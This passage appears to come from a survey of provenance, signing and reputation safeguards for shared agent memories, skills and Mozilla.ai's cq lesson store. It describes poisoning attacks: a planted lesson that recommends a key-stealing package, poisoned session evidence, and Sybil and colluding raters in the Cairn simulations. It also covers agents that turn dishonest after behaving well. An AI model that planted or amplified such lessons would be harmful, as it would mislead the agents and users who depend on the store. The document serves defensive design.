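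A system can also lose labels altogether when models paraphrase and combine text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes this problem and notes that distrusting everything derived from outside sources could prevent much useful work. Keeping labels outside the text solves part of the problem. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), the gate reads only origin records kept by the platform, and when it is unclear which memory supports an action, the gate treats the action as based on the least trusted candidate. *SafeFlow* (2026) carries labels along with messages between agents and does not let a model's explanation remove them. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels single memories instead of whole sessions, so one doubtful web page need not make the whole session untrusted.

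Signed origins don't show how a model uses its memories. If it pieces together an account number from several memories, software can't be sure which ones it used. When untrusted memories are in the model's context, Motwani's system denies any action that the model does not attribute to a memory. This is safe, but it can block actions that the untrusted memories did not influence.

### An honest signer with poisoned evidence

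The strongest reason to doubt a signed skill is that its signer may be honest but mistaken. In PoisonedEvolution, the attack that Chen and colleagues tested, every step after collecting the sessions could have had a correct in-toto record.

Lineage therefore has to extend past the signer to the sessions and the people who contributed them. SLSA does not require this for software. Its levels apply to a single build, so a program can meet Level 3 while including components that meet no level. This lets projects improve one at a time, but the same rule for a distilled skill would leave out the part the attacker controls. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a similar gap in software ingredient lists, which name a program's components but do not record which session introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it.

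The lineage must also show which sessions support each instruction. Suppose 5% of sessions draw on an untrusted source. A batch of 30 sessions has a 79% chance of including at least one of these, so a rule that gave each skill the trust level of its least trusted session would reject most skills. If each instruction drew on four sessions and the system recorded which ones, only about 19% of instructions would depend on an untrusted session. But that record would have to come from the model that wrote the skill, and it might be wrong. Another party can sometimes check a software build by repeating it and comparing the files, but repeating a distillation would seldom produce the same text.

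Complete lineage records let a system require independent contributors, although attackers can still get around that rule with Sybil identities. The records are more reliable for cleaning up after someone discovers poisoning, because they show which skills to withdraw.

### Stolen keys and revocation

A thief with a signing key can give any item a valid signature. In-toto limits the damage by giving each step its own signers. Someone who stole a tester's key could fake a passed test but could not replace the skill. The project owner can also require several testers to sign. Stealing the owner's key is much worse, because the thief can then rewrite the layout.

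If a signer's key is stolen, the owner can revoke it by publishing a new layout without it. Records signed with that key then no longer count, including genuine ones from before the theft. A public log with reliable timestamps could let a receiver keep those earlier records, provided somebody knows when the theft happened.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates are meant to make revocation unnecessary, but an attacker who takes over a login account can still obtain new ones. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that account owners must watch the log for certificates they did not request, because Sigstore does not do this for them. The protection from short lifetimes also depends on correct software. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw that let someone with one stolen login token keep producing valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers had fixed it on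 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it.

Revoking a key does not remove what agents have already learned from items signed with it. In Motwani's enforced system, withdrawing a source also removes everything it influenced, but this works only if the record of origin was kept when the agent took notes.

### Privacy

The records that make an item traceable can also expose the people behind it. Someone who signs with a personal account through Sigstore may put their e-mail address in a permanent public log. A list of the sessions behind a skill could show who worked on a confidential project and when. Hashing the sessions gives only limited protection, because anyone who can guess a short or predictable text can hash the guess and check whether the hashes match.

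SLSA permits pseudonyms, which let a receiver recognise a returning contributor without learning their name. A pseudonym used consistently still links all of that person's contributions, and pseudonyms make it harder to detect when one person runs several accounts.

Alternatively, a trusted checker could see the private records and publish only a signed verdict. SLSA defines a format for such verdicts, and Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) describes using them for that project's software images because few people check the full provenance themselves. For a shared skill, the checker might certify that at least three known contributors supported each instruction, without naming them. Receivers would then have to trust the checker, and an investigator tracing a poisoned instruction would still need access to the private records.

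## A public store of lessons for agents

A company can limit its shared memory to contributors it knows, but a public store takes lessons from strangers, so its users need some other reason to trust the lessons. Mozilla.ai, which belongs to the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, proposed such a store in March 2026. Wilson (2026) named it cq in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* and compared it with Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. In cq, agents would write the answers and people would decide which to publish.

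### What a lesson contains and where it goes

A knowledge unit in cq is a short record with fixed fields. Wilson's main example is about the payment service Stripe. According to its summary, one version of Stripe's interface answers excessive requests with code 200, which normally means success, instead of the usual error code, 429. The action field contains an instruction for agents to look for an error message inside every reply. Other fields record the subject, the contributor, the people who approved the unit and the confirmations it has received. The example lists 847 confirmations from 312 organisations, but these figures only illustrate the format. Their dates start in January 2025, over a year before work on cq began.

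Each unit belongs to one of three tiers. The local tier is an agent's own notebook, the organisation tier holds lessons that one organisation's agents share, and the public tier, called the global commons, is for everyone. Agents search with `query` and submit lessons with `propose`. They use `confirm` when a lesson has worked and `flag` when it is wrong, stale or a duplicate.

An organisation would review its lessons internally before sending them to the public reviewers, while individuals could nominate lessons straight from their local store. Nominating a lesson would leave the original in place, so the contributor would keep it even if the nomination were rejected.

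Public lessons have to be general, and generalising can go beyond the evidence. In another of Wilson's examples, 12 agents find that one internal service needs a timeout of 15 seconds during batch jobs, not the documented five. The public version says that internal services may need three times their documented timeout at busy periods. It includes advice to check, which helps, but the 12 confirmations concern a single service. Reviewers could also merge similar nominations into one unit. Merging is safer when several organisations have made the same observation, as with the three in Wilson's example that had each received duplicate payment notifications.

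### The planned safeguards

The proposal would give each contributor a verified identity tied to the organisation that runs the agent. Contributors would earn reputation when varied sources confirmed their lessons, and three confirmations from three organisations could count for more than 800 from two. When an agent proposed a lesson, automatic filters would look for prompt injection, personal data and bias towards a vendor. Further checks would follow when the lesson was promoted to a wider tier and when it was retrieved. A person would approve each promotion. Confidence in a lesson would start to fall after 90 days without a new confirmation.

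*Architecture*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation, says that a good reputation would not exempt anyone's lessons from review. But Wilson also suggests letting contributors with good records review other people's lessons, which would give attackers a reason to build a reputation. Wilson would forbid contributors from reviewing their own lessons, but an attacker could get around this with a second account.

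Some related systems ask contributors to stake money that they lose if a lesson proves bad. Wilson warns that this could let rich contributors "pay to pollute" the store, for example by telling agents always to use their product. If the stake were $1,000 and reviewers caught nine in ten such lessons, a company would lose an average of $9,000 for each one published, which may be cheap for advertising. Wilson would therefore give stakes less weight than human review and independent confirmations. Another suggestion is to make new claims expensive and confirmations cheap. This would encourage honest agents to report back, but faking confirmations would also be cheap unless identities were hard to obtain.

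### What exists so far

Much of this was still a plan when Commonplace, a project that builds a knowledge base for agents and people, examined the code. The May 2026 version of its review, *cq*, found working local and shared stores and an approval step that kept agents from retrieving a shared unit until a person had accepted it. It found no filter or identity system in the code that handled proposals and searches. The March version had found the same gap.

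| Safeguard | Proposal | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verified and tied to an organisation | GitHub or Google sign-in on the hosted service, and access keys for agents |
| Confirmations | Weighted by the variety of sources | A fixed increase in confidence for each one |
| Filters | At entry, promotion and retrieval | None in the proposal and search code in May; a checklist for the contributor's agent |
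| Human review | Before each wider tier | Before a unit becomes visible in a shared store |
| Ageing | Confidence falls after 90 days | Not in the version reviewed in May |
| Public commons | Open to nominations | Open to readers, but only Mozilla.ai adds units |

The software also handled an agent's own lessons differently from the proposal. When an agent connected to a shared store, the program uploaded its local units and then deleted the local copies. Searches returned only approved units, so an agent could lose access to its own lesson while that lesson awaited review. Wilson had called this kind of deletion an unacceptable risk.

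A unit starts with a confidence of 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15, so five confirmations alone raise it to 1. *CLI*, Mozilla.ai's guide to the command-line program, still gave the same amounts in November. As with trust in MAPLE-Guard, confidence tends to rise when confirmations exceed a certain share of the reports. Here that share is 60%, so a lesson that fails for a third of its users would still tend to gain confidence. Local searches rank units by relevance multiplied by confidence, so a new lesson has to be twice as relevant as one with full confidence to rank equally.

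Mozilla.ai had launched a hosted version by May. According to *cq exchange*, this version gives each user a private store and lets every agent read the commons, but people outside Mozilla.ai could not add or nominate public units at launch. That was still true in late November, when *Introduction*, another page of the documentation, said that Mozilla.ai was supplying the commons and that community nominations were "on the roadmap". For now, using the commons means trusting one publisher, so the lack of reported poisoning there isn't evidence of how well the safeguards would work on contributions from strangers.

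### A true lesson for one version

Another of Wilson's examples concerns Three.js, a library for drawing 3D graphics in web browsers. Release r128 lacks CapsuleGeometry, a ready-made capsule shape, so the lesson is for agents to use CylinderGeometry instead. Later releases include CapsuleGeometry.

In the local tier, the lesson is useful as long as the agent's project stays on r128, but in the organisation tier it may reach a project with a newer release. The planned format has a field for frameworks but no separate one for a range of releases. It uses such fields to rank results, not exclude them, so the agent has to notice "r128" in the text. The filters would let the lesson through because it contains nothing harmful.

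Human review is the best chance to catch the problem. Wilson concedes that reviewers provide legitimacy rather than verification, because they cannot reproduce the conditions an agent worked in. Wilson is too pessimistic about this lesson, since a reviewer could load two releases of Three.js and see which one lacks the shape. But a reviewer who asks only whether the lesson is true could approve it without adding which releases it applies to.

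If someone shortens the lesson and drops the release number, it becomes false for newer projects. Agents working on those projects follow it, see the cylinder appear on the screen, and confirm the lesson. Each confirmation restarts the 90 days. An agent would have to try CapsuleGeometry to discover the mistake, but agents that follow the lesson don't use it.

Decay could also hide the accurate version of the lesson. That version will always be true of r128, but its confidence will fall if few projects still use that release. Specifying the range of releases a lesson covers would serve projects on older and newer releases better than a time limit. Wilson acknowledges that cq needs a way to tie lessons to versions. *Architecture* describes the Stripe lesson as permanent, although Wilson explains how a new unit would replace it if Stripe changed its codes.

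### A planted lesson

Suppose an attacker publishes a software package that fixes a common build error but also steals access keys. The attacker proposes a lesson recommending the package. Once outside nominations open, the attacker nominates the lesson as an individual, which avoids an organisation's internal review.

The planted lesson would look like an ordinary installation tip to the entry filter. In *Show HN*, a discussion that peteski22 opened on the programmers' forum Hacker News in March 2026, a user called NitpickLawyer described the same difficulty with skills. NitpickLawyer's team had decided against hosting a public skill marketplace because advice to install a good library reads much like advice to install a malicious one. A human reviewer might catch the planted lesson by looking up the package and finding that its owner is unknown. A reviewer who read only the tip would have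 little evidence for judging it, and Commonplace notes that a unit contains no excerpts from its sources.

If the lesson gets through, agents install the package, the error goes away, and they confirm the lesson. As with a poisoned skill in SkillClaw, the support comes from honest, unconnected users, so it would satisfy the planned diversity requirements. Decay never begins because confirmations keep arriving. When somebody discovers the theft and flags the unit, its confidence drops by only 0.15. A report of a security problem should instead suspend the unit until a person has examined it, although the store would then need to stop people from using false reports to suspend good lessons.

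Verified identity would help investigators find the attacker's other lessons. It would help less if the attacker had put the advice on a web page and an honest company's agent had turned it into a lesson, because the record would name the honest company.

On Hacker News, PAndreew suggested testing each claim in an isolated container with dummy data. This could catch the package if it stole dummy keys during the test. Another user, ray_v, replied that anything less than a complete solution would still be unsafe. No store could meet that standard, and a test that stopped most planted lessons would be worth having. But the package's owner could add the theft only after the test, as the criminals on skills.sh did with their copied skills.

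The contributor's own agent also checks candidate lessons before showing them to its user, using the VIBE checklist described in *First Line of Defense for cq*. The agent looks for exposed information, unintended effects, blind spots and unusual cases, and suggests a rewrite if it finds a serious problem. In one example, an agent speeds up a program by removing a step that seemed redundant but was a security check. Mozilla.ai says people are needed to judge exposure and unintended effects, but the agent assesses both first, and a hurried user may accept its assessment. VIBE can help honest contributors avoid mistakes, but attackers control their own agents and can skip it. Mozilla.ai says VIBE does not replace filters on the server.

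### Whether later confirmations are independent

*cq* (2026), Mozilla.ai's announcement of the project, says that "knowledge earns trust through use, not authority". How much use can justify trust in a lesson depends on whether using the lesson also tests it.

cq's instructions tell an agent to search the store before starting unfamiliar work, and an agent can confirm only a lesson already in the store. Most agents that confirm a lesson will therefore have read it first. Requiring confirmations from several organisations makes it harder for one party to supply them all, and requiring several model families reduces shared mistakes. Even with both requirements, the agents will still have started from the same text.

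A confirmation means little if the agent would have given it anyway, and the same was true of the Discord reply that Doug and Mira accepted. An agent that follows the Stripe lesson adds a check for hidden errors, and its program then handles ordinary payments correctly whether or not the lesson is true. The agent has to exceed the rate limit to learn whether Stripe sends the wrong code. If one agent in 100 did so, about eight of the 847 confirmations would be real tests. The other 839 would be useful evidence that the extra check caused no obvious trouble, but not that the lesson is true.

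An agent that solved the problem before searching the store would give much better evidence. This could already happen in cq at the end of a session, when a user can ask the agent to look back for lessons and the agent searches for existing units to avoid duplicates. If it finds a unit that matches something it worked out alone, cq could count the match as an independent rediscovery, but the published format has no field to distinguish this from a confirmation after reading.

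The store could also withhold a lesson from a few agents at random, much as Chen and colleagues proposed testing agents without a new skill. Suppose 1,000 agents ask about a problem and 50 don't receive the lesson. If 30 of the 50 hit the error, compared with 20 of the other 950, the lesson clearly helps. Some agents would waste time on a known problem, and the method would not suit warnings about dangerous actions.

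### Objections to a public reputation score

Ars Technica's *Mozilla dev's "Stack Overflow for agents" targets a key weakness* (2026) called the idea potentially useful but said cq would have to deal with security, data poisoning and accuracy to be widely adopted. On Hacker News, raphman pointed out that few people would spend years writing good Stack Overflow answers to prepare one attack, but a network of bots could quickly build a reputation from trivial lessons. saidnooneever worried that agents would compound one another's hallucinations by validating them. jacekm was more optimistic about private use, and expected a store to work well inside a company, where engineers often solve the same problems on similar software.

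perfmode raised the most precise objection, citing a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric, global reputation score can resist Sybil identities. A score is global if everyone sees the same one, and symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of endorsements and not on who the accounts are. An attacker can create a fake account for every real one and have the fakes endorse one another in the same pattern. The copy of the most trusted account then gets the same score as the original.

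perfmode's alternative is for each agent to calculate trust starting from people its owner already trusts. The fake network then has no influence unless somebody in that circle endorses one of its members. This should resist bots much better, but new users may know nobody in the network, and a trusted person can still endorse a bad lesson by mistake. Verified identity also breaks the symmetry, provided the checks stop one person from registering many organisations.

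### How a reputation system coped with dishonest raters

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a community reputation service that agents use to rate tools, data sources and other agents. Cairn has been tested in a way that cq's planned reputation scheme has not. Like cq, it has to combine reports from strangers, though it does not rate individual lessons.

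Each rating is between 0 and 1. Cairn keeps two totals that both start at 1: α, to which a rating s adds s, and β, to which it adds 1 − s. Ratings based on weaker evidence count for less, and the influence of every rating halves every three days. The published score is

score = cμ + (1 − c)/2

where μ = α/(α + β) is the average, n = α + β − 2 is the amount of recent evidence, and c = n/(n + 3) is the confidence. With no ratings, c is 0 and the score is 0.5. Five perfect ratings raise the score to 0.72, whereas five confirmations take a cq unit to full confidence. Three days later, without new ratings, the Cairn score has fallen to 0.63.

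A single rating of zero therefore lowers a new entry's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. But 50 perfect ratings from fake accounts would raise it to 0.95, and Chard and colleagues acknowledge that such Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat. The three-day half-life suits services, which may break at any time, better than it suits lessons. After a month without new ratings, only about a thousandth of the old evidence would remain.

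Chard and colleagues simulated agents that used and rated one another, some dishonestly. Agents that gave every colleague a zero did little damage while they were a minority, but as they approached half of the raters, Cairn wrongly marked nearly all the honest agents as bad. The failure is sudden because, if every rating is 0 or 1, the score falls below 0.5 exactly when zeros outnumber ones. Scores drop before the false alarms begin, since a perfect agent would score only about 0.6 if 40% of its ratings were malicious zeros. Groups that praised their own members and marked down everyone else also escaped detection once they were the majority.

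Other agents behaved well at first and then began giving wrong answers. Cairn caught 95% of them before the simulation ended. But because Cairn forgets old ratings, a caught agent gradually returned to use and did more harm before it was caught again. A store should permanently remove any lesson it finds to be malicious, rather than let the lesson's bad record fade.

How well bad agents were detected depended heavily on how agents used the scores. Chard and colleagues measured detection with F1, which is 1 when a system catches every bad agent without false alarms. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose colleagues at random and 0.94 when they chose better-rated ones more often. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to use anyone below a cut-off, because agents that nobody used received no new ratings. cq's ranking could have a milder version of this problem. A few false flags might push a legitimate lesson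 so far down the results that too few agents would try it to restore its confidence score. Occasionally including a low-ranked but harmless lesson would give it a chance to recover.

Upvotes were a poor guide to the quality of agents' comments on Moltbook. Chard and colleagues had a model rate comments by 5,000 agents, and the ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (0.03). A second model mostly agreed with the first, so the ratings were consistent, but both models could be wrong.

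Warnings were also harder to find than recommendations. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's real records with descriptions of past tasks, the tool or source the agent had used was generally among the first five results 72% of the time, but only 34% of the time if its reviews were mostly negative. Accounts of failure resembled the task descriptions less closely. So an agent that finds no warning about a tool has little reason to conclude that the tool is safe.
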